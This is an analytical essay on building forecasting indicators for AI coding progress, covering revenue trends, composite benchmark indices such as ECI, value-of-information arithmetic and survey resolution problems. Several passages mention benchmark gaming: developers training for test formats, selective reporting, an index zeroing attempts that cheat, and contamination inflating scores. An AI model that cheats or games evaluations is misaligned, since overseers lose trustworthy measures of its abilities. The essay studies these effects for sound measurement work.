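The AI Futures Project's revenue anchor rests on the finding that the leading developer's annualized revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. As a formula, revenue at an index value of *E* is

*R*₀ × 10^((*E* − *E*₀)/15),

where *R*₀ is today's revenue and *E*₀ today's index value. Each extra point raises revenue by about 17%.

The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because any two quantities that rise this steadily will fit each other well, whether or not one causes the other. In August the project put the index's growth at 15 points a year, and Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. One advantage of the fit over a plain trend in time is that the revenue forecast changes if slower data-center construction holds back the index or automated research speeds it up.

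Anthropic's own figures give a rough test.

| Date | Annualized revenue | Growth since the previous row, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $0.087 billion | |
| December 2024 | $1 billion | 14x |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | 9x |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | 53x |
| October 2026 | $81 billion | 3.7x |

The first three figures come from Futurum Group. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the fourth from Anthropic's announcement. The tenfold trend fits the whole period well but can be badly wrong over a few months. Using the formula backward, to estimate capability from revenue, would imply that the index rose by about 11 points in the first five months of 2026 and by less than 4 in the next five. It's much more likely that something other than capability changed.

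Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, suggests several possible reasons for the slower third quarter: users disliked some of Anthropic's models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive, and summer may be a slow season. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, and the $81 billion figure suggests that it did. The first two reasons concern competition. When customers switch companies, both companies' revenue changes, but what AI can do stays the same. This is a reason to prefer the combined revenue of several developers, provided that they count partner sales in the same way.

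The AI Futures Project distrusts a straight extrapolation partly because of profit margins and the share of computing power that goes to customers. Anthropic's accounts show how much these could matter. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose 31-fold, from $0.38 billion to $11.6 billion, while its revenue per dollar of computing rose about 5-fold, from $0.40 to $2.08. These figures imply that its spending on computing rose only about 6-fold, from $0.94 billion to $5.6 billion. Better models probably explain part of the rise in revenue per dollar, since customers will pay more for them, but higher margins, more efficient software and a shift of chips from research to customers would have the same effect.

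If revenue per dollar of computing stopped rising, revenue could grow only as fast as spending on computing, which at that pace is about fourfold a year. The size of the world economy also limits revenue. Three more years of tenfold growth from $81 billion would give one company $81 trillion a year, more than half of what the world economy now produces. The project's assumption of five- to sevenfold growth a year is therefore more reasonable than extending the historical trend, but may still be too high.

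The choice of growth rate makes a fairly small difference, because revenue doesn't have far to grow under most guesses. If a company would earn $1 trillion a year when it reaches the Automated Coder milestone, getting there from $81 billion takes 13 months at tenfold growth a year, 19 months at fivefold and 23 months at the 3.7-fold rate of the past summer. The $1 trillion figure is less certain than the growth rate, because nobody has observed a company with an Automated Coder. A guess of $3 trillion would be just as defensible, and would add another seven months at sixfold growth a year. The project notes that revenue might not rise exponentially with the index even if margins and everything else stayed the same.

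### Which sources can decide a question

| Source | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Audited annual accounts | Anthropic's $4.6 billion for 2025 | They arrive months after the year ends |
| Unaudited quarterly accounts | Anthropic's $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026 | The company may revise them |
| Company statements | Claude Code's $2.5 billion in February 2026 | The company chooses the definition and the date |
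| Press leaks | OpenAI's $70 billion in September 2026 | The source may not explain the definition |

Leaked revenue figures can be accurate. In August, Fortune (2026) reported from documents that Anthropic's revenue was more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter and $4.73 billion in the first, and the prospectus later confirmed both figures. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) gave an annualized figure for the end of July that fits the third-quarter accounts. The leak about OpenAI went wrong because the $70 billion and $50 billion figures measured different things, so a more reliable informant wouldn't have helped. Leaked quarterly revenue is therefore safer to use than leaked annualized revenue.

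A question can also go unresolved when the company hasn't published the document that would settle it. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion, but they became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. Anyone writing a question about a private company has to decide in advance whether a verified leak of audited accounts counts.

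Anthropic's listing in November 2026 makes its total revenue a much better indicator, because a listed company has to publish accounts every quarter, even when they are unflattering. Its first audited results as a public company should appear by about the end of March 2027. It doesn't have to keep publishing an annualized revenue figure, and that figure was blank in both the first version of the prospectus and its November amendment. A question should therefore be about the revenue of a named quarter instead.

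Anthropic's listing does little to help measure revenue from coding. The company's accounts divide revenue into usage-based fees and subscriptions, and Claude Code brings in both. Listed companies can group similar products together, so future reports may not separate Claude Code's revenue either. A question about that revenue still depends on Anthropic choosing to announce a number, so its writer should specify what happens if Anthropic doesn't.

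## Combine benchmarks into an index

Company accounts rarely show how fast coding ability is improving, and the benchmarks that do show it tend to stop being useful within a year or two. A composite index is meant to outlast them by adding harder tests as the old ones saturate. The two main ways to build one are averaging a chosen set of tests and using statistics to place every model and test on a common scale.

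### An average of chosen tests

Version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis is a weighted average of nine tests in four areas, with each area counting for 25%. The coding area consists of FrontierCode 2.0 (15%) and Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%), a set of 66 tasks that an agent carries out on a command line. If a model scores 40% on FrontierCode and 50% on Terminal-Bench, coding adds 6 + 5 = 11 points to its index.

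A weighted average is easy to follow, and the index's owner can choose weights that suit its purpose. But every model needs a score on every test, and replacing a test changes every model's index. Suppose a model scores 90%, 80% and 70% on three equally weighted tests, for an index of 80. If the owner replaces the first test with a harder one on which the model scores 30%, the index falls to 60 even though the model hasn't changed.

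Something like this happened to the real index. A blogger who writes as datamager noticed that its top score was 69 in August 2025, when GPT-5 was new, and 61 by the time of GPT-5.6. On a plot of the published scores, AI would have appeared to get worse.

### A common scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by estimating how hard each test is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which resembles one that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

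1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty in the same units, and *α* is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point, and it is steep when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, which has unusual machine-learning tasks and a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35.

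A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes whose predictions come closest to the real scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They didn't use release dates or computing power in the fit, so they didn't assume the steady rise in capability that they found.

The scores don't determine where zero is or how big a point is, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That is 24 points above GPT-5, or 1.2 times the distance between the two anchor models.

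### How shared tests join old and new models

Turning the equation around gives a model's capability from one score *p*:

*C* = *D* + ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / *α*.

In an invented example, an old test has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. Model X scores 50% on it and model Y scores 75%, so X's capability is 150 and Y's is 161. Y then scores 20% on a harder test with the same slope. Since Y's capability is 161, the new test's difficulty must be 175. Model Z takes only the new test and scores 52%, so its capability is 176. X and Z have no test in common, but they can now be placed on the same scale, 26 points apart.

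In practice the new test's slope is also unknown, so Y alone isn't enough. Linking the two tests requires at least two models with scores on both, and preferably many more, because scores are noisy and models have different strengths.

The link can also carry an error from one test to another. Suppose Y had trained on the old test's tasks and would otherwise have scored 65%. The correct values would then be 156 for Y's capability, 170 for the new test's difficulty and 171 for Z's capability. Y's training would have raised Z's estimated capability by 5 points, even though Z never took the old test. The error would be smaller if many models had taken both tests, unless their scores on the old test were all inflated in the same way.

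### When harder tests have to take over

Z would score 93% on the old test. The 15-point difference in capability between Y and Z produces an 18-point difference in score on the old test and a 32-point difference on the new one, because the curve flattens near the top.

The information that a test provides about a model's capability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.19 for Y on the old test and only 0.06 for Z, so the test would need almost three times as many tasks to measure Z as precisely as Y. If it has *n* tasks, the standard error of the capability estimate is roughly

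1 / (*α* × √(*n* × *p*(1 − *p*))).

With 400 tasks, that comes to 1.2 points for Y and 2.0 for Z. A new test of the same size would measure Z to within 1.0 point. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that a test's owner can put all the questions near one difficulty, which gives a precise result over a narrow range, or spread them out, which gives a noisier result over a wide range.

ECI has no maximum, but it is precise only where there are benchmarks of about the right difficulty. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models had done well on them yet. For this kind of index, datamager suggests keeping at least three benchmarks that are too hard for the best models. Only two of the Artificial Analysis benchmarks met that standard when datamager's post came out.

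A shortage of hard tests could even remove the best model from the index. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, after adjustments for guessing and broken tasks. This is a sensible way to avoid noisy estimates, but a model that scored above 90% on everything except three very hard tests would get no ECI, so a question about the highest published ECI would not count it.

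The adjustment for broken tasks matters most near the top of a test. *Included benchmarks* explains that Epoch AI rescales scores on benchmarks with a known error rate so that the highest possible score becomes 100%. The easier tiers of the first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43%, so a raw score of 40% there counts as 70%. The best model scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified. If that test had a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, the score would imply a capability of 164 without an adjustment, 172 with a score ceiling of 90%, and 183 with OpenAI's ceiling of 84%. A real fit would also revise the difficulty, and other tests would pull the estimate back, but I would still want to know which ceiling the owner had used.

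### Gaming, and the scores that developers choose to publish

An index limits how much one gamed test can raise a model's overall score. The Coding Agent Index, which Artificial Analysis also publishes, is an equal average of three tests, so inflating one by 12 points raises the total by 4. On a fitted scale, the effect depends on how many tests are used to score the model. If a test has a slope of 0.1, a rise from 50% to 62% adds 5 points to the capability estimate based on that test alone. The model's overall estimate rises by about half a point if it is based on ten equally informative tests, and by a little over one point if it is based on four.

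Averaging benchmarks doesn't remove a bias they all share. If every coding test in an index accepts patches that maintainers would reject, adding ten more like them makes the index more precise but doesn't correct the error. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimize for benchmarks, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. If they do, the index understates the gap between open and closed models.

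Selective reporting is a problem because a fitted index uses whatever scores are available. If a developer publishes only its model's four best results, the model's index value will be too high. Epoch AI reduces this risk by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are favorable. However, it also takes each model's highest score across settings, such as different amounts of reasoning, which favors models tested in many settings.

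The choice of benchmarks also affects a fitted index. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any new data.

### How much one number explains

ECI assumes that a single number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but the assumption works fairly well. ECI's predictions explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25.

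They also tested whether the index could predict METR's time horizons, which were not then part of it. They fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models that had one, then predicted the horizons of the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average every time. The samples were small, but a general index predicted this coding-heavy measure better than the best-known coding benchmark did. Epoch AI has since made METR's time horizons one of ECI's components, so agreement between the two is no longer independent evidence.

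Some of this success arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* found consistent progress on every dimension it could observe. Suppose general ability rises by 14 points a year and depends only on a model's release date, while each model also has its own strength or weakness in coding, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Among models released evenly over three years, general ability would explain 94% of the variance in coding scores. Among models released evenly over three months, it would explain about 10%. An index that tracks the long-run trend very well can therefore still be poor at identifying which of several models released around the same time writes the best code.

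Coding is one of the clearest exceptions to the general pattern. Ho and colleagues' index underpredicted Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified and overpredicted Gemini 2.0 Flash's. They cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found that two components explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first is close to general capability. The second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", is a profile of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics that is common in Anthropic's models.

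The units are also open to question. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that neither ECI nor time horizon is a true interval scale. ECI rises roughly linearly and time horizon exponentially, and the post treats them as nearly the same trend plotted on different vertical axes. Stretching the upper part of the ECI scale would turn a steady trend into an accelerating one without changing how the models rank. METR's finding that Anthropic's version of the index has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before therefore warrants some caution.

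Detecting acceleration is hard even if the scale is right. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, their method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag cases for further investigation.

### Indices for coding alone

Epoch AI publishes a software-engineering version of ECI (SWE-ECI). Its *Domain-specific ECI* describes the method, which takes the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from its software-engineering scores alone. A model with a SWE-ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on coding tests as a typical model with a general ECI of 160, but less well on other tests.

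SWE-ECI can't show whether coding is improving faster than other abilities, which many forecasters would hope to learn from it. If models improved at coding twice as fast as at everything else, coding scores would rise more for each point of general capability. The general fit would then give the coding tests steeper slopes, so the higher scores would imply about the same capability as before. Epoch AI also sets the two anchor models to 130 and 150 on this scale, so SWE-ECI rises at the same overall pace as ECI.

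SWE-ECI is useful for comparing models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have had a higher SWE-ECI than general ECI. Claude's shortfall in mathematics may be closing, since the math scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general ECI. SWE-ECI could also reveal a sudden jump in coding ability by one model or company.

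The Coding Agent Index covers 322 tasks. Its three equally weighted parts are FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and SWE-Atlas-QnA, in which an agent answers questions about how a codebase works. The index rates a model together with its scaffold, which is closer to what customers use than a model alone. An attempt scores zero if a developer's safety filter blocks it. Some tasks involve finding security flaws, so a stricter filter could lower a model's score without making it worse at programming. Artificial Analysis publishes the share of blocked attempts, which is the most that refusals could have lowered the score.

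### How indices drift

The Coding Agent Index had eight versions in its first seven months.

| Version | Started in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May | Part of SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Atlas-QnA |
| 1.1 | June | DeepSWE in place of SWE-Bench Pro |
| 1.2 | July | All-or-nothing marking on SWE-Atlas-QnA |
| 1.3 | July | Further changes to that marking |
| 1.4 | August | Terminal-Bench 2.1, and zero for attempts that cheat |
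| 1.5 | September | Terminal-Bench 4.0, a new version of DeepSWE and a new judge for SWE-Atlas-QnA |
| 2.0 | October | FrontierCode 1.1 in place of DeepSWE, and another new judge |
| 2.1 | November | FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.1 |

Most of these changes were improvements. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro a month before OpenAI published its audit. But SWE-Atlas-QnA is the only benchmark that has been in the index from the start, and a change in scoring rules can affect the index as much as a new benchmark. SWE-Atlas-QnA has about ten criteria per question. If an agent meets each one independently 90% of the time, it scores 90% with partial credit and about 33% under an all-or-nothing rule. Switching to the all-or-nothing rule would lower the index by 19 points.

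The Intelligence Index had nine versions in 2026, four of which started in September. In January, Artificial Analysis removed LiveCodeBench and two other tests that VentureBeat reported AI companies had long cited in their marketing. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that better grading had raised scores slightly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a saturated science test and gave more weight to held-out tasks. Coding's weight fell from 25% in January to 20% in September, then returned to 25% in October.

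These changes are hard to predict from saturation alone. For example, datamager estimated that the scientific coding test SciCode would stay useful past 2028, but Artificial Analysis removed it in October 2026. In archived leaderboards that datamager compared, one version change moved scores by about 30% on average, and by up to 50% for the worst-hit model.

Old models can also disappear from an index. Raschka's online gallery of language models lists some that have a score on version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index but not on version 5.0. Globaia, which runs a public dashboard, switched from the Intelligence Index to ECI in November because version 5 covered only the newest models and could no longer show progress since 2023. Artificial Analysis now offers a fitted scale of its own, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, for comparing models released years apart.

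ECI drifts differently because Epoch AI fits all the models together, so new data can change the score of a model that nobody has retested, typically by a few points. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so a 3-point revision equals two and a half months of progress. The estimates are uncertain by a similar amount. The 90% interval for o3, for example, runs from 145.3 to 148.5.

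Revisions to the two anchor models affect every other model's score. If new data made the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 look 10% smaller relative to other distances, keeping them at 130 and 150 would stretch the scale, and a model at 174 would move to about 177. Epoch AI has also said it may revisit the anchors.

The method has changed too. Aigazine reported an update that gave each model one value based on its best results, instead of separate values for different settings. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a statistical method with better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The number of tests has grown from 38 in Ho and colleagues' paper to 59, although Epoch AI's *Overview* still gives the number as 41.

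Anthropic's AECI started from Epoch AI's code but uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so an AECI value isn't comparable with an ECI value.

### What a question about an index has to fix

- **The version.** For a weighted average, this means the number of the version and what happens when the owner replaces it. At the recent rate, version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index is unlikely to include the best model of late 2027. A question could instead ask whether one named company's best model will rank above another's on whatever version is current. For ECI, the question should name the general or the software-engineering index and say what happens if Epoch AI moves the anchors.
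- **The date of the data.** Someone should save a copy of the published values on the closing date, and later revisions shouldn't count. The starting value needs a date as well, because a forecaster who compares a 2026 value from an old fit with a 2027 value from a new one will mistake part of the revision for progress.
- **The minimum number of component tests.** Epoch AI requires only two usable scores for SWE-ECI, so one gamed test can supply half the evidence. Requiring four would be safer, though it might exclude a new model for some weeks. For the Intelligence Index, the question should exclude the estimates that Artificial Analysis sometimes shows before it has finished testing a model.

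For example, a question could ask whether any model with at least six component scores will have an ECI of 190 or more in the values published on December 31, 2027. Growth of 14 points a year from Fable 5.2's 174 in November 2026 would just reach that threshold. But Fable 5.2 was 5 points above the earlier trend. Growth at the same rate from o3's 147 in April 2025 would have reached only 169 by November 2026, and about 185 by the end of 2027. The forecaster has to decide whether the 5 extra points are a lasting gain, a lucky set of scores or the start of faster growth.

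## Choose a set of indicators and write the question

Forecasting whether the ECI will reach 190 is worthwhile only if the answer would change someone's forecast of the target outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute measures this with value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn about the outcome from the answer, averaged over the possible answers. Forecasters can use it to compare benchmarks, merge rates and revenue figures on one scale.

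### Value of information

Suppose a forecaster gives a target outcome a 30% chance, and an indicator is equally likely to resolve yes or no. She would raise her estimate to 50% after a yes and lower it to 10% after a no.

For an outcome with probability *p*, the variance *p*(1 − *p*) is a simple measure of uncertainty. It is zero when the forecaster is certain and highest at 50%.

- Before the answer, the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.
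- After a yes it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and after a no it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.
- The average of the two is 0.17, so the expected gain is 0.040.

A yes leaves this forecaster less certain, but the indicator can still be useful because the gain is an average over both answers. Learning the outcome itself would be worth 0.21, and the indicator is worth about a fifth of that.

Now suppose gaming turns 40% of the would-be noes into yeses. The chance of a yes rises from 50% to 70%, and the yeses are now a mixture. The probability of the outcome after a yes is

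(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 0.7 = 0.386.

The forecast after a no is still 10%, but a no happens only 30% of the time. The expected variance is 0.193 and the gain falls to 0.017, less than half of what it was. This assumes the forecaster knows how common the gaming is. If she doesn't, she will still move to 50% after a yes, which is too high.

Drift has a similar effect. If there is a 25% chance that the indicator has stopped tracking the outcome altogether, a yes should move the forecast only to 45% and a no only to 15%. The gain is then 0.0225.

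An answer that would move the forecast a lot can still be worth little if it is unlikely. If a yes would raise the forecast from 30% to 90% but has only a 2% chance, the gain is 0.007. By the same calculation, the earlier question about coding uplift passing 5x is worth 14 times as much as the one about a benchmark score passing 85%.

### What people learned from measuring it

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used value of information to look for better questions about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and asked each for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would shift their estimate of that risk a lot. A conditional tree is a diagram of these events and the size of each shift. The method also works for choosing coding indicators.

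The researchers turned these events into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be with and without it. The researchers compared 13 of the questions with the ten most popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average.

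Even so, the best question removed only 6.3% of the uncertainty. The third best, about revenue from deep learning, removed 1.7%, and the best of the popular questions removed 0.28%. The sample was small, and some of the forecasts were snap judgments. Nobody knows yet whether the forecasters will change their minds by as much as they said. The researchers hope to check this as questions resolve from 2030.

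McCaslin and colleagues measured uncertainty with entropy instead of variance:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

They divide the gain by the starting entropy, because someone who is already nearly certain has little left to learn. In the example above, entropy falls from 0.881 bits to an average of 0.734, a gain of 0.147 bits, or 17% of the maximum. With gaming, the gain is 0.067 bits, or 8%.

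*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) notes that measures like these two usually agree but don't have to. Suppose a second indicator has a 25% chance of ruling the outcome out, and otherwise raises its probability from 30% to 40%. Its gain is 0.030 by variance, less than the first indicator's 0.040, but 0.153 bits by entropy, slightly more than the first's. Entropy gives more credit for near-certainty, so it suits forecasters whose scoring rule heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

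Dai and colleagues also measured value of information from real changes in belief. They had AI models propose smaller questions related to 293 questions on a prediction market, then compared the market's price in the 24 hours before and after each smaller question was answered. For questions from the best models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, prices moved only slightly more than they did around random moments. Newer models may do better. Asking a model for a list of candidate indicators takes little effort, but I expect most of the list to be weak, and a forecaster should still put numbers on each candidate.

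It is worth copying their rule that a question nobody can resolve scores zero, however interesting it is. Someone choosing an indicator can do this by multiplying its gain by the chance of a clean resolution. A question close to the target with a gain of 0.10 and a 30% chance of resolving scores 0.030, which is less than the 0.036 for a more distant question with a gain of 0.040 and a 90% chance.

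### The four designs compared

| | Held-out and renewed tasks | Benchmark paired with a field measure | Revenue and adoption | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Likely, unless new tasks are harder | Likely for the benchmark, slower for the field measure | None for revenue | Slow, if the owner keeps adding harder tests |
| Gaming | Little copying, but training for the format is possible | Hard, because people judge the work | Subsidies and accounting choices can raise revenue | One gamed test matters little, but a shared bias remains |
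| Drift | Some, when the tasks change | Reviewers' standards and the choice of tasks change | Large, from prices, margins and competition | Some, from new versions and revised estimates |
| Cost | High for the owner | Highest, with months of skilled people's time | Almost none | High for the owner, almost none for the reader |
| Ease of resolution | Good, if the owner publishes every result | Poor | Good for a listed company's total, poor for coding alone | Good, if the question fixes the version and date |
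| Distance from coding uplift | Far | Near | Medium | Far |

No design is best in every row, and the one closest to coding uplift is also the hardest to resolve. A forecaster who can use several indicators should therefore combine designs, preferably ones that fail for different reasons, because they are less likely to all fail together.

Two indicators as badly gamed as the one above are each worth 0.017 alone. If the same gaming affects both, for example because they are benchmarks with the same format and developers train for it, their answers always match and the second adds nothing. If their errors are unrelated for any given outcome, the pair is worth 0.034, almost as much as one indicator without gaming. Two yeses would then raise the forecast from 30% to 48%, one yes and one no would lower it to 14%, and two noes to 3%.

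Real indicators fall between these cases, because some causes of error, such as a bad scaffold or the best model being kept private, affect several of them at once. McCaslin and colleagues dealt with such overlaps by asking forecasters how likely each combination of answers to four questions was and what it would imply. This takes more work than treating the answers as unrelated, but it avoids counting the same evidence twice.

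### Resolution problems in the AI Digest surveys

AI Digest's survey for 2025 had careful question texts and still ran into several problems. Most came from changes that its organizers couldn't control.

**An owner abolishes the category.** The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk level in each of four areas. OpenAI replaced its whole risk framework in April 2025, after two of the four questions had already resolved as yes. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected the other two, on persuasion and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, to go unresolved. But in the final results, as Epoch AI reports them, only the persuasion question is unresolved, and the CBRN question counts as a yes. That may well be right, since OpenAI still tracked biological and chemical risks under a new name. But the median forecaster had given it a 30% chance, and the wording didn't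 make clear whether the forecast would count. The writer of a question should describe what it measures in their own words as well as by the owner's label, and specify who decides the answer if the label disappears.

**Someone corrects the result.** Epoch AI first gave the best OSWorld score as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The human score in the survey's materials was 72.4%, so the correction would have changed the answer to a question about whether AI would match people on this test by the end of 2025 from no to yes. A question needs a deadline after which corrections no longer count. A few months is probably enough to catch most mistakes.

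**A reported score may cover only part of the test.** The RE-Bench question specified the original seven tasks, but the best available score, 1.13, covered five. An average of 0.5 on the other two would have made the overall score 0.95, and an average of 1.5 would have made it 1.24. The missing tasks could therefore have put the result above or below the median forecast of 1.1. In a milder case, a trader on the matching market for SWE-bench Verified pointed out that OpenAI reported scores on 477 of the 500 tasks. A score of 80% on those could be anything from 76.3% to 80.9% on the full set. The question text should specify a minimum number of tasks and how to treat missing ones, for example by counting them as failures.

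**The starting value changes while people are forecasting.** OpenAI announced o3 partway through the survey, and the organizers updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened. Some people still reasoned from the old SWE-bench Verified score of 55%. Epoch AI lists 71.7% as the later starting value, although this is the best-of-five score that Binksmith and colleagues refused to count. Under their single-attempt rule, the record in December 2024 was about 62%. The Cybench reference score of 35% was also out of date because the organizers didn't know that a US government institute had measured 45%.

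The starting value should follow the same rules as the final one and include a date. If it has to change, the organizer should record which forecasts came before the change. AI Digest did this well when OpenAI announced o3. According to the AI Futures Project, its rankings cover 138 people who forecast before the announcement and 275 who forecast after it.

**A merger can change what a company's revenue includes.** The revenue question covered OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. After the question opened, xAI acquired the social network X, whose advertising sales have little to do with AI. The organizers decided to estimate xAI's AI revenue separately, which is sensible but replaces a published number with a judgment. Anyone writing a question about a company's revenue should specify in advance how to count it after a merger.

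### Successors and retirement

The 2026 survey included a rule for handling a new version of METR's time-horizon tasks, which Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* reproduces. An updated set is used if it is "a clear successor with comparable difficulty" at each task length. That is better than having no rule, but two tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. Redwood Research estimates a 20-fold gap between time horizons on different kinds of task, so people could disagree widely about what counts as comparable. The rule also doesn't cover what happens if the new set isn't comparable, and METR's November tasks are much longer than its old ones.

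Mixing results from the two task sets can change the answer. Suppose the best model had a time horizon of 5 hours on the old tasks, and a year later another model has a time horizon of 40 hours on the new ones. That looks like three doublings, or one every 4 months. But if the older model would have scored 7.5 hours on the new tasks, there were only 2.4 doublings, or one every 5 months. A trader on Manifold noticed this kind of problem after METR's January revision, which raised the late-2025 values and so would make growth in 2026 look slower. The safest rule is to compare only models that METR has measured on the new tasks, including the older models.

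The market's text also names Eli Lifland as the final judge, who may include models tested after the end of the year. Naming a judge is much better than leaving disputes open. In 2025 Lifland kept his name off the rankings because he was making these decisions. But he also publishes forecasts of coding automation, so a judge without a well-known forecast would be slightly better.

Benchmarks that change their tasks regularly also need a rule for which score counts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asked about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarterly batch of problems. The institute treats 33% as a floor for the answer, even though later problems may be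 harder. This avoids disputes, but it lets one easy batch set the record permanently. Averaging the last four batches would be fairer.

A question can also stay open after its benchmark has been withdrawn. In September 2024, Metaculus opened a question about when models will reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified. A year later, the question's 15 forecasters expected this to happen in January 2026. The question stays open until December 31, 2061, almost 36 years after OpenAI withdrew the benchmark. A score of 90% would still settle it, although that is above OpenAI's estimate of the score ceiling.

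A retirement trigger avoids this. It is an event, such as an audit that finds too many broken tasks, after which the question no longer depends on the benchmark. The question text then needs a fallback. Canceling the question is the simplest, but it can bias the results because benchmarks tend to become unusable sooner when models improve quickly. If half of the fast-progress cases are canceled and none of the slow ones are, the remaining questions will make progress look slower than it was. Another measure, or a decision by judges named in advance, is usually a better fallback.

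Clauses about cheating need the same care. The SWE-bench Verified question allowed the organizers to adjust or disqualify scores if contamination had raised them substantially. OpenAI's audit didn't estimate the size of that effect, and without an estimate nobody could have calculated the adjustment.

### A set of questions for coding uplift

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether coding uplift at a leading AI company will be high by the end of 2027. The threshold should separate the views people hold. In the simple uplift model with a doubling time of five months, Kokotajlo's 2x in August 2026 becomes about 11x by the end of 2027, and a starting value of 1.2x becomes about 3x. A threshold of 5x would separate these two views.

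**The target question.** Will coding uplift at Anthropic or OpenAI be at least 5x in the fourth quarter of 2027?

- Coding uplift is the time that a random sample of the company's software work would take without AI, divided by the time it takes with AI.
- The source is the central estimate of an outside group with access to the company's staff and data, published by June 30, 2028. If there are several estimates for one company, the median counts.
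- The estimate counts even if the company redacts the evidence behind it, since METR could still share its main conclusions about Anthropic freely.
- A company's own announcement doesn't count, because outsiders can read the same evidence differently, as METR did with Anthropic's early warning threshold.
- If nobody publishes an estimate, three judges with no job or shares at either company decide whether 5x is more likely than not. The question names them before it opens.

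This question may well end with the judges, which is why it needs indicators that resolve more reliably.

**Field measure.** Will at least 40% of contributor-days in OpenAI's public Codex repository contain more than 24 hours' worth of work in the fourth quarter of 2027?

Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to this repository. It asked language models to estimate how long each merged change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days contained more than 24 hours of estimated work, up from 2% a year earlier. If the odds keep growing at that rate, the share will be about 43% by the end of 2027. With an uplift of 5x, a contributor would do 40 hours of such work in an eight-hour day.

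Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would build less or build differently. The same language model should grade both periods. If regrading changes the 8% figure, the threshold becomes five times the new one. The repository is public, so someone else can repeat the analysis if Epoch AI doesn't. If OpenAI closes the repository, the judges choose another large public project run by an AI company.

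**Held-out benchmark.** Will any model score at least 75% on FrontierCode 2.0, as run by Artificial Analysis?

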